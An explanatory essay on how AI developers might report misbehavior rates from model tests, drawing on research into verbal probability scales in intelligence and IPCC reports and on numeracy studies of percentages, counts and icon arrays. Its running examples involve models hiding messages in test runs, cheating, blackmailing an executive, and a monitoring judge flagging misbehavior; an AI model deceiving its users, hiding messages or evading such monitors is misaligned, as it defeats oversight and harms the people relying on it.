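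Once the outcomes were known, the researchers compared the original forecasts with the rounded ones. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with seven categories. The loss did not depend on extreme forecasts, short-term questions or a particular scoring method. People without unusual education or numeracy could also make useful fine distinctions.

The loss, though consistent, can be small for any single forecast, and the forecasters were tournament volunteers rather than government analysts. However, comments by Friedman and his coauthor Barbara Mellers to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum suggest that the loss matters most where AI reports need precision. Friedman said that the gains from precise forecasts were especially large for very rare events, and Mellers said that rounding discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

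The argument against rounding is simpler for misbehavior rates, because testers can show the difference between 21 percent and 44 percent by counting misbehavior across enough runs.

### The case for words

Intelligence agencies have reasons for preferring words to numbers. The UK government explains that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. In a leading textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues, Mark Lowenthal asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". If an analyst has only a gut feeling, a vague word may describe it more honestly than a number.

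A range can express the same vagueness, though, without leaving readers to guess how wide it is. "Between 55 and 80 percent" is as imprecise as "likely" on the US scale. A misbehavior rate also comes from a count rather than a gut feeling. It can still look too precise when there were few runs, but a confidence interval shows that uncertainty better than a vague word. Model C's result would be clearer as "0 of 100 runs, which is compatible with an underlying rate of up to 3.7 percent" than as "a remote chance". The argument for words is stronger when developers judge the probability of a catastrophe, for which they have no cases to count.

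*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. Critics of numbers had feared the opposite. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. That is a reason to train the people who produce the numbers, though it applies more to personal judgments than to counts.

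Supporters of verbal probabilities also argue that people prefer them. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred words when giving a probability but numbers when receiving one. Words are easier to produce and may protect the writer, because a phrase like "may well" is hard to prove wrong, but neither advantage helps the reader.

A better objection is that the scale is impractical. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the US scale restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. Much analysis reaches officials in a quick email or phone call, where a seven-point scale is out of place. A rough word would also be enough for some decisions about AI models. If a company would never accept an assistant that hides messages half the time, it doesn't need to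 know whether Model B's rate is 48 or 52 percent.

Analysts who object to numbers can also come to accept them. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial that ran from 2004 to 2011 in a Canadian intelligence unit, in which analysts added scores out of ten to their probability phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Members of the unit objected at first that numbers would make their judgments look like scientific measurements. According to Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, they got used to the numbers and began to pay more attention to the judgments.

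Words may also push readers toward a decision in a way that numbers don't. In an experiment cited by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although another group had assigned both phrases the same probability. Kent had similarly written that a 30 percent chance of something important deserves attention, but that calling it "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the analyst intended. A developer could take advantage of this without stating anything false. "It is unlikely that the model will hide the message" directs attention to the runs that went well, while "there is some possibility that the model will hide the message" directs it to the others.

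### Nothing below 1 percent

On the US scale, there is "almost no chance" that Model A will hide the message in any one run and a "roughly even chance" that Model B will. Many headlines about AI tests don't make such differences clear, but someone who reads only these words should come away with very different impressions of the two email assistants.

Both scales distinguish poorly between small rates. The lowest US category, "almost no chance," covers 1 to 5 percent, so a writer who had to pick a term for a rate of 0.01 percent would use the same one as for Model A's 1 percent. On the UK scale, "remote chance" officially covers both rates, although one is 100 times the other. It would also cover Gray Swan's cheating scores for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8 percent) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 percent).

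It is sensible for an intelligence scale to stop there, because an analyst who thinks a coup is very improbable rarely has the evidence to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. But Ho and colleagues criticize the US scale for neglecting very low and very high probabilities, which can matter greatly to decision makers. AI testers can sometimes measure such rates, so they have even more reason to want terms for them.

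Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the extremes, perhaps even for 0 to 1 percent, and the scale that climate scientists use has a term for probabilities below 1 percent. But readers tend to interpret extreme terms as less extreme than intended. In Kucharski's quiz, "almost no chance" was the lowest of the 19 phrases, yet a tenth of the participants put it at 10 percent or more. Readers would probably also read a new term for 0.01 percent as a higher probability unless the writer printed the number beside it.

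## Likelihood terms in climate assessments

Climate scientists use a scale of likelihood terms that extends to lower probabilities than the scales used in intelligence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews climate research for policymakers. Many events in its reports can happen only once, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, so its authors, like intelligence analysts, can't estimate probabilities by counting cases. Since 2001, they have expressed many of their judgments in words with defined probability ranges. One reason, according to Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), is that experts who could not agree on a number could still agree on a word. Otherwise, they might have left the event out.

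Psychologists have tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on more than 11,000 readers, most of whom took them to mean less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended.

### Seven overlapping terms

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
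| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

In the 2001 version, the ranges met at their edges, so "unlikely" meant 10 to 33 percent. In the 2010 version, most of them overlap. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33 percent, including all of "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". An event with a 5 percent chance is therefore both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

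The overlap helps a team that can rule out a high probability but doesn't know how low the true one is. "Unlikely" means only that the probability is at most 33 percent. But readers will often assume that the team would have written "very unlikely" if it had meant that. Three of the seven terms are correct for Model A's 1 percent chance of hiding the message in any one run, so a developer could choose whichever sounded best. Only "about as likely as not" fits Model B.

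### When authors may use them

Like intelligence agencies, the IPCC separates likelihood from confidence. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these levels are not probabilities.

IPCC authors choose their terms according to how much they know. If they can't measure something or understand it poorly, they describe only the evidence and the agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they add a level of confidence where they can. They give the likelihood of an outcome only when they can estimate it, and their confidence should then be high or very high. They don't have to state that confidence, so "likely" on its own in an IPCC report implies good evidence. US intelligence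 analysts, by contrast, state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.

The guidance also forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean "we don't know". Mandel and Irwin suspected that many of their participants had used 50 percent this way.

When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a numerical range or a full probability distribution without likelihood terms. A misbehavior rate from thousands of runs across many scenarios would meet that condition, at least as a statement about the test. Authors would usually have too little information to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so they would describe only the evidence and how far experts agree.

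### The 2009 experiment

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. One sentence described a large and sudden change in a system of ocean currents this century as "very unlikely". For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability.

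One group saw only the sentences, and a second could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two other groups saw the dual format in every sentence, one with the IPCC's ranges and the other with narrower ones.

| Term | Intended meaning | Median best estimate without a range in the sentence | Median best estimate with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
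| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no range, the median was 33 percent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The word "very" was supposed to cut the upper limit by more than two thirds, but it did not change the median.

The IPCC's table hardly helped people interpret "very unlikely". Among those who could open it, 52 percent gave a range entirely above the official limit of 10 percent, compared with 51 percent of those who had no table. Printing the range in the sentence worked better. Across the terms, the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53 to 41 percent. The share of people who put at least two terms in the wrong order, such as by giving "very unlikely" a higher probability than "unlikely", fell from 64 to 50 percent.

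The width of the printed range also affected how readers interpreted the terms. Those who saw the narrower ranges gave "very unlikely" a spread of 12 percentage points, compared with 20 points for those who saw the IPCC's ranges. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggested that authors keep the word but narrow the range when the evidence allows. One finding might then be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)".

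The figures for the two negative terms may exaggerate the problem. To get enough sentences with these terms, the researchers rewrote four IPCC sentences, and some became double negatives. One called it "very unlikely" that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". A volunteer who lost track of the negatives could easily have given a high number. Kucharski's 2026 online quiz asked about phrases without such sentences, and the median answer for "highly unlikely" was only 5 percent.

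### From one campus to 24 countries

The same researchers repeated the comparison in a survey of the US public, published in 2012. Readers again placed the terms too close to 50 percent, and those who saw the dual format again distinguished best between them. In the first study, people's attitudes to climate change were not consistently related to how they read the words. In the second, readings varied with ideology and views on climate change, but the dual format helped regardless of those views. If readers of AI reports behave similarly, people who fear AI and people who dismiss the danger may read the same word as different probabilities, and a printed number could help both groups.

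The largest study, published in 2014, had 25 samples in 24 countries and used 17 languages. The project report, which Grantome, a database of research grants, reproduces, gives 10,792 valid responses. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of four terms. Everyone in one group had the IPCC's table, and everyone in the other saw the range beside the word. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarized the results for an IPCC meeting on communication:

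| Term | Estimates within the official range, with the table | Estimates within the official range, with the range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 37% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 38% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

The dual format also separated the terms better and made their meanings more similar across languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC meant. The dual format helped consistently, though the size of the improvement varied between samples.

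None of these experiments had a group that saw only numbers, so they can't show that the word contributed anything. In Mandel and Irwin's study, which had such a group, the word made no measurable difference.

### The disagreement that remains

In the 2014 study, 60 percent of the estimates were outside the intended range even when the sentence included that range. For "very unlikely", about two thirds of the estimates were at or above the 10 percent limit printed beside the term.

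This could be because some participants gave their own opinion of the climate claim instead of the authors'. Careless answers would also push the average toward the middle, because a reader who misjudges a 5 percent chance can go only 5 points too low but 95 points too high.

The IPCC's definitions may also be part of the problem. Ho and colleagues built two new scales from American participants' own definitions of the four terms in isolation. On the more successful scale, "very unlikely" meant 0 to 15 percent, "unlikely" 15 to 40, "likely" 40 to 75 and "very likely" 75 to 100. They then checked this scale against how British and Australian participants had read the IPCC's sentences. The new ranges contained 50 percent of the British estimates and 45 percent of the Australian ones, compared with 27 and 25 percent for the IPCC's ranges, even though the participants had been able to consult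 the IPCC's table and had never seen the new scale.

The new scale would be awkward to adopt as it is. It has no term for the middle, so a 41 percent chance counts as "likely", which few scientists would want to write. It also raises the limit for "very unlikely" from 10 to 15 percent. That matches how people use the phrase but makes it even less informative about small rates.

The IPCC's critics worry mainly about "very likely". Budescu and colleagues found that a quarter of their volunteers read it as less than 70 percent, which could lead people to underestimate how sure scientists are about warming. For AI tests, the greater problem would be at the low end of the scale, where the same tendency to read terms as closer to 50 percent makes a small rate look large.

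Suppose Model A hides the message 1 percent of the time and Model B 50 percent of the time, and a developer reports these rates as "very unlikely" and "about as likely as not." If readers took "very unlikely" to mean 33 percent, as the median volunteer did in 2009 without a printed range, they would think Model B hides messages about one and a half times as often as Model A, when it actually does so 50 times as often. With the range beside the word, the median was 17 percent, which would make the ratio about three. Even at the 5 percent from Kucharski's quiz, readers would think Model A misbehaves five times as often as it does. "About as likely as not" leaves much less room for this error because its meaning is near the middle of the scale.

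This would shrink the apparent gap between the two rates by making the low one seem higher. A reader could notice and remember the difference between the two phrases and still believe that Model A hides a substantial share of the messages. Using words instead of numbers would also hurt developers most when their models rarely misbehave.

### Hurricanes and snow flurries

The seriousness of an event can also change how people use probability words. Patt and Schrag tested this with 152 science students at Boston University. Half the students played a television weather forecaster and chose from the IPCC's terms to describe a 10 percent chance of either a hurricane devastating the Boston area or early snow flurries. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but more students chose a stronger term, such as "medium likelihood" or "likely", for the hurricane.

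The other half played viewers who heard that the hurricane or the flurries were "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and picked a range of probabilities. The most common answer was 1 to 10 percent for the hurricane and 10 to 33 percent for the flurries.

Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the likelihood of serious events and that listeners expect this and correct for it. In ordinary conversation, the two habits may cancel out. A fixed scale stops writers from exaggerating, but readers may keep correcting and so underestimate the most serious risks. In their example, a hurricane with a 10 percent chance of causing $10 million in damage has an expected cost of $1 million. If people read the chance as 5 percent, they will prepare for only half that cost.

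Another possible explanation for the experiment's result is that people think hurricanes near Boston are rarer than early snow, and so read the same phrase as a lower probability for a hurricane. Patt and Schrag cite research in which people gave a "slight chance" of rain a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because it rains more in London.

An earlier study by Weber and Hilton, which Patt and Schrag describe, tried to separate the two explanations. Participants estimated the probability a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" for conditions ranging from warts to cancer. At first, they gave lower probabilities for the more serious conditions. When they learned that all the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell for the life-threatening ones.

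The severity of an outcome can therefore raise or lower the probability that readers infer from a term. If a developer used "very unlikely" for two behaviors with the same measured rate, such as blackmailing an executive and deleting a temporary file, readers might infer different rates. Developers also can't rely on readers to know how common such behaviors are, the way readers might know how often it rains in London. Choosing a stronger or weaker word to compensate would be risky, because nobody knows in advance whether a given reader will adjust it up or down. Giving the rate as a number and describing the severity separately would be safer.

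Giving numbers reduces this problem but may not remove it. In another experiment that Patt and Schrag cite, people read that a traveler had a 30 percent chance of catching mild malaria. They tended to call this "somewhat unlikely" if they thought the destination was Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if they thought it was Honolulu. The Calcutta group later recalled a higher percentage.

Vague descriptions of events cause similar trouble. In the 2009 study, volunteers read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a precise rise in sea level. Other differences between the sentences could have contributed, but Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. "Model A hid the message in 1 of 100 runs" gives readers the rate and the behavior,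 both of which they would have to guess from "Model A is unlikely to misbehave."

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Another disadvantage of "unlikely" is that it is negative. Smithson, who worked with Budescu's team on a reanalysis of the 2009 data, compared the answers for "very likely" and "very unlikely", subtracting the latter from 100 to make them comparable. In his account of the work, *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), he reports that the answers for the negative term averaged closer to 50 percent and varied more between readers. This happened in all four groups, including those that saw numbers. In three of the four, about a quarter of the volunteers thought "very unlikely" could mean a probability above 80 percent. The double negatives may account for some of this, since Smithson found them more confusing than any other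 combination.

Smithson counted the probability phrases in the IPCC's 2007 report. Of the 63 he found, 57 were positive, mostly "likely" and "very likely", and six were negative. Climate scientists rarely needed negative terms such as "unlikely" because they were mainly reporting what they thought was true. AI developers who report small misbehavior rates would need negative terms most of the time.

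Research by the psychologist Marie Juanchich and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change*, described by Euronews (2025), found that the negative term "unlikely" made scientists seem more divided than a positive phrase such as "a small probability" did. The IPCC uses "unlikely" for events such as a very large rise in sea level. The word draws attention to the event not happening, and it resembles how people express doubt or disagreement in conversation. The researchers argue that the IPCC may be unintentionally eroding trust in science.

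Testers who count 1 case of misbehavior in 100 runs of an AI model may all agree on the count and on what it means. If they call the misbehavior "unlikely", a reader could wrongly take the word as a sign of a dispute, and then discount the result or suspect that some testers thought the model was much worse.

Positive terms have drawbacks too. In earlier experiments on the IPCC's wording, participants found a negative set of terms more useful for deciding, although they trusted the positive terms more and were less inclined to blame whoever had used them when a decision turned out badly. A positive phrase could also alarm some readers more than "unlikely" would, since it draws attention to the runs that went wrong.

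Writers can't always solve the problem by stating the opposite outcome. Smithson doubts that readers would treat "very unlikely that the currents will change abruptly" and "very likely that they will not" as equivalent, and the second version still contains a negative. In AI tests, the opposite of misbehaving is usually something the model did, so a developer can often describe it without a negative. For example, a developer can write that Model A "passed the message on in 99 of 100 runs and hid it in 1". This reports both outcomes, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend for outcomes such as dying and surviving, to avoid a framing effect.

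### Applying the scale to misbehavior rates

Some researchers have proposed that AI safety reports adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms. The experiments support pairing each term with a number, as the IPCC does, provided that the number appears beside the word every time and not only in a table at the front. They give less reason to print the official range when testers have a more precise figure. "A small probability (about 1 percent in this test)" would be more useful than "very unlikely (less than 10 percent)", because the second phrase would also be true of a model that hid the message in 9 of 100 runs.

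The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely," is the hardest to adapt to AI misbehavior because it covers everything from 0 to 1 percent, and many of the rates that AI developers need to compare are in that range. The term would apply to both GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent in Gray Swan's cheating test and the 0.005 percent of ChatGPT replies in which GPT-5.4 produced extremist content. Those figures measure different things, but a reader who saw only the term would not know that one is 160 times the other.

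Climate scientists, like intelligence analysts, rarely need finer distinctions among very low probabilities. Smithson counted one use of "extremely unlikely" in the IPCC's 2007 report and none of "exceptionally unlikely". But if a developer reduced Model A's misbehavior rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, preventing 999 of every 1,000 cases, the IPCC's term for the rate would stay the same.

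## Percentages, frequencies and pictures: what numeracy research found

A writer who prints a number beside the word still has to choose how to present it. Model A's rate could appear as 1 percent, as 1 in 100 runs, or as a picture with one dark dot and 99 pale ones. Readers don't always react to these formats in the same way, even though the rate is the same. Most of the research comes from medicine, where doctors explain side effects and the chance of disease to patients, but the closest parallel to a report on AI misbehavior is a study about releasing patients from a psychiatric hospital.

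### 20 percent and 20 out of 100

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists another expert's risk estimate for a patient, Mr. Jones. One group read that patients similar to him had an estimated 20 percent chance of committing an act of violence in the first several months after discharge, and 21 percent of that group refused to discharge him. Another group read that an estimated 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit such an act, and 41 percent of that group refused.

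The likely reason is that counts evoke "more frightening images," as Slovic and colleagues argue. "20 out of 100 patients" makes readers picture 20 people who attack someone, while "a 20 percent chance" makes them picture only Mr. Jones, who will probably harm nobody. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up, similarly suggests that people can visualize counts more easily than probabilities.

The format also affected the clinicians' own estimates. They gave lower likelihoods on average when they answered with counts rather than percentages. But at any given likelihood, they judged a patient more dangerous if the figure was a count. An expert who switches from percentages to counts may therefore give a lower estimate but make the risk sound worse.

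A count of runs could have a similar effect in an AI report. Readers told that "Model B hid the message in 50 of 100 runs" may picture the model hiding a message again and again. The effect may be weaker than it was for Mr. Jones, because a program run is harder to picture than a violent patient. The effect would probably be stronger for blackmail than for deleting a temporary file.

Jurors face the same problem when they judge how dangerous a defendant is. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several formats for presenting a hypothetical defendant's risk of violence to 155 former jurors. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of this research, advises expert witnesses to present the risk in more than one format so that jurors don't overestimate it.

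### Who is affected by the format

How people react to a format can depend on their numeracy, which researchers usually measure with a short test. In 1997, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues used three questions:

- How many times will a fair coin come up heads in 1,000 flips? (500)
- If the chance of winning a lottery prize is 1 percent, how many of 1,000 people with one ticket each will win? (10)
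- If 1 in 1,000 tickets wins a car, what percentage of tickets win? (0.1 percent)

About a third of the women who took this test thought the coin would come up heads fewer than 300 times, although nearly all had finished high school. The third question matters most for AI reports because many misbehavior rates are below 1 percent.

Ellen Peters and colleagues used a longer test in 2006 to compare more and less numerate people. In one experiment, participants judged a psychiatric patient whose risk of violence was given as either 10 percent or 10 out of 100. Less numerate participants thought the patient was more dangerous when they read "10 out of 100." More numerate participants gave similar answers for both formats, perhaps because they easily convert one into the other.

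In another of their experiments, participants chose between two bowls of jelly beans. In the small bowl, 1 of 10 beans was colored, giving a 10 percent chance of drawing a colored one. In the large bowl, 9 of 100 were colored, a 9 percent chance. The large bowl was the worse choice, but 33 percent of the less numerate participants picked it, compared with 5 percent of the more numerate.

People focus on the number of cases (the numerator) and pay too little attention to the number of chances for a case to occur (the denominator). Psychologists call this denominator neglect. In a 1997 experiment, Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

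If readers of AI reports do the same, a model that misbehaves in 80 of 10,000 runs might seem more dangerous than Model A, with 1 of 100, despite its lower rate. The developer that tested more thoroughly would then get the worse reputation.

### Which effects are well supported

Single experiments like these can mislead, so it helps to know how often other researchers found the same thing. Making Numbers Meaningful is a large review of experiments, published through 2020, on presenting health information to the public. It includes 316 articles about probabilities. It scores the credibility of each finding, then rates the evidence for each effect as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient.

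Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, report how these choices affect the apparent size of a single probability:

| Change in format | How large the probability seems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count out of 100 instead of a percentage | No difference | Strong |
| "1 in X" instead of a percentage or a count out of 100 | Larger | Strong |
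| Picture of affected and unaffected cases instead of a number | Smaller | Strong |
| Picture of affected cases only instead of a number | Larger | Strong |
| Picture of affected and unaffected cases added to a count | No difference | Strong |
| Familiar risk added | No difference | Moderate |
| Story about someone affected added | Larger | Moderate |

The ratings are judgments by a small team, and a "strong" rating doesn't mean that all the findings agreed. For example, five of the 12 findings behind the third row showed no difference. The results on denominator neglect conflicted so much that Ancker and colleagues rated the evidence insufficient.

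The first row seems to contradict the study of Mr. Jones, but that study tested clinicians, and the review left out studies of professionals. The experiments behind that row also measured how likely an event seemed, not how much it worried people, and frightening images would affect worry most. Finally, the review did not separate more numerate from less numerate readers, so it could miss an effect that occurs mainly in one group. A percentage and a count out of 100 therefore probably give most readers the same idea of how often Model A misbehaves, but the count may still worry some of them more.

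### What a bare percentage leaves out

It is easy to give a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for this reason. The guide's preferred version, "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", states both the group and the period.

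The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that an antidepressant gave them a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. Some patients thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters. When the psychiatrist instead explained that three to five out of every ten patients have such a problem, patients were less anxious about the drug, because the count corrected this misunderstanding.

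Reporting Model A's rate as a count would make it harder to leave out the reference class, because "1 in 100" needs a noun after it. But a percentage works just as well if the writer includes the noun, as in "1 percent of test runs".

Extra decimals also make percentages harder to use. Holly Witteman and colleagues (2011) found that people remembered a cancer risk best when it was a whole number and trusted it most when it had no more than one decimal place. More decimals made the risk seem larger. "0.8 percent" is therefore better than "0.80 percent" or "0.812 percent", which would also look too precise for a test with only a few hundred runs.

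### "1 in X"

Writers often simplify a count so that the first number is 1. Model B's 50 in 100 becomes 1 in 2, while Model A's 1 in 100 stays the same. Only the second number then differs between models, and it gets larger as the rate gets smaller.

In a 1999 study, David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked 633 women which of two risks was larger. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73 percent answered correctly. When the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112, only 56 percent did, not much better than guessing. Women who chose 1 in 384 may have done so because 384 is the larger number.

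*How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) says that "1 in X" makes it hard to tell which of two probabilities is larger. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which people did better with a shared denominator and two in which the format made no difference. In one of the studies that found no difference, people did better with "1 in X" than with percentages.

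There is more evidence that "1 in X" makes a single probability seem larger. Of 22 findings in the review, 16 showed this effect. But the effect may be small. In 2014, Miroslav Sirota and colleagues found it in only two of five experiments and called it a "smaller-than-you-think phenomenon" in their paper's title.

Rates are safer to compare when they share a denominator. In Gray Swan's cheating scores, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent is 1 in 125, and Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1 percent is about 1 in 24. A reader who skims these could easily think the model with 125 is worse. If both are written per 1,000, as 8 and 41, the higher rate has the larger number.

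A shared denominator also makes it easier to calculate the difference, here 33 in 1,000. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people calculate differences better with counts out of 100 or 1,000 than with percentages or "1 in X".

(The phrase "1 in 100" belongs to both formats. Next to "50 in 100", it has a shared denominator. By itself or next to "1 in 2", readers may treat it as "1 in X".)

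### "Doubled" and "cut in half"

An absolute change is the difference between two rates, such as the 25 percentage points between 50 and 25 percent. A relative change is that difference as a share of the starting rate, in this case half. A developer could truthfully say "We cut misbehavior in half" after lowering Model B's rate from 50 to 25 percent or Model A's from 1 to 0.5 percent, but in 1,000 runs Model B would hide 250 fewer messages and Model A would hide five fewer.

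Gigerenzer and colleagues describe the effects of a 1995 warning that gave people only the relative change in a risk. A UK government committee warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The studies behind the warning had found an increase from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year.

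Benefits also look larger when they are described in relative terms. In 1993, David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs, one described by its relative benefit and the other by its absolute benefit. About 57 percent chose the drug described by its relative benefit, about 15 percent chose the other, and the rest had no preference or could not decide.

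*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 14 of 17 findings. Relative changes affected people's intentions more than pairs of rates did, even when people also saw other figures, so printing the two rates beside "cut in half" may not fully correct the impression.

A writer who reports that Model B misbehaves "50 times as often" as Model A could add the absolute difference, 49 more hidden messages in 100 runs. Rates of 0.01 and 0.5 percent have the same ratio but differ by only about one message in 200 runs.

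Benda and colleagues report moderate evidence that people worry less about a drug's side effect when the increase is stated separately (3 more people on top of 10 in 100) than when they compare the two totals (10 in 100 and 13 in 100). A developer that reported only a new model's extra cases of misbehavior could benefit from this, so it would be fairer to give both totals as well.

The "number needed to treat", a medical format that avoids percentages, is how many patients have to take a drug for one of them to benefit. Similarly, if a developer halved Model A's rate, the change would prevent one hidden message in every 200 runs, on average. *Evidence-based risk communication*, an earlier systematic review, found that numbers needed to treat can reduce patients' understanding, while absolute risks and visual aids can improve it.

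### Comparison with a familiar risk

Readers often can't tell from the number alone whether 1 percent is high or low. Comparing it with a familiar risk, such as the chance of a car accident, might help, but the evidence is mixed. In the studies that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, adding the probability of another event generally didn't change how likely the first one seemed. One study found that comparisons helped less numerate readers, but not more numerate ones, distinguish between probabilities. Another, using a number line with a comparison marked on it, found the reverse.

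People also respond to how a risk compares with the average. In an experiment that Benda and colleagues describe, people thought a drug's effectiveness was more important if they read that their risk was above average than if they read that the same risk was below average. A misbehavior rate could likewise seem more serious if a report describes it as above the average for current models.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a study of how to present risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, warns that people can see comparisons between very different risks as unhelpful or even manipulative. If a developer compared how often a model blackmails with how often airlines lose luggage, readers could reasonably object that blackmail is much worse than a lost suitcase. Comparing the model with another model on the same test avoids this problem because the behavior is the same.

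### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, each standing for one case. Model A's grid would have 100 dots, with one dark dot for the run in which the model hid the message. Model B's grid would have 50 dark dots. Readers see the affected and unaffected cases together, so they don't have to remember the denominator.

*Too Worried to Judge* provides some evidence that this helps people tell probabilities apart. The study presented medical information about breast cancer and hypertension either as icons or as written counts. Participants then rated how probable each disease was:

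| Format | Average rating for breast cancer | Average rating for hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Icons | 3.89 | 5.20 |
| Written counts | 4.39 | 4.86 |

The two diseases had different probabilities, but only the people who saw icons gave reliably different ratings. They also found the information easier to understand.

Three of four studies found that people are better at identifying the larger probability when the dark icons are grouped together than when they are scattered. Readers have to count scattered icons, although scattering might seem more honest because misbehavior can occur in any run.

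A picture that shows only the affected cases, such as a row of four dark dots for a 4 percent risk, makes the risk seem larger than the number does and leaves out the 96 cases in which nothing happened. Benda and colleagues found that such pictures also make differences between risks seem larger. A chart of misbehavior rates can have the same flaw if its vertical axis ends at 5 percent instead of 100, because a 4 percent bar would then fill most of the chart's height.

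Icon arrays are impractical for very low rates. A grid of 1,000 dots can show the difference between 8 dark dots for GPT-6.2 Astra and 41 for Claude Fable 5.2. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would need a grid of 100,000 dots, and most readers would never find the single dark one.

For such rates, a developer could use a number line on which each mark is ten times the one before, so that 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally far apart. This makes small rates easy to distinguish but places 1 percent much closer to 50 percent than on an ordinary scale. In medical studies, showing a risk on such a line with other risks for comparison also made people more concerned than stating it as "1 in X" did.

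### How counts can both clarify and alarm

Gigerenzer and others have long recommended counts because they help people reason, while the study of Mr. Jones suggests that counts frighten people. Both claims can be true because they concern different tasks.

The benefit for reasoning appears mainly in problems that involve a base rate, which is how common something is before anyone tests for it. Model A hides the message in only 1 percent of runs. Suppose the judge from the first section, which catches 85 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs, flags one of Model A's runs. Many people would ignore the base rate and conclude that the flagged run almost certainly contains real misbehavior.

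The answer is easier to see with counts. Model A hides the message in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the judge flags 85 of those 100. The judge also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 clean runs. So 85 of the 184 flagged runs, or 46 percent, contain real misbehavior. For Model B, the judge would flag 4,250 real cases and 50 clean runs, so about 99 percent of the flagged runs would contain real misbehavior.

These are natural frequencies, counts that all come from the same group of cases. They already include the base rate, so readers only have to compare 85 with 184. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, analyzed 20 years of research on such problems. In their full analysis, published in 2017, about 4 percent of people found the right answer when the problem used probabilities, and about 24 percent did when it used natural frequencies.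 That is a large improvement, but most people still got it wrong.

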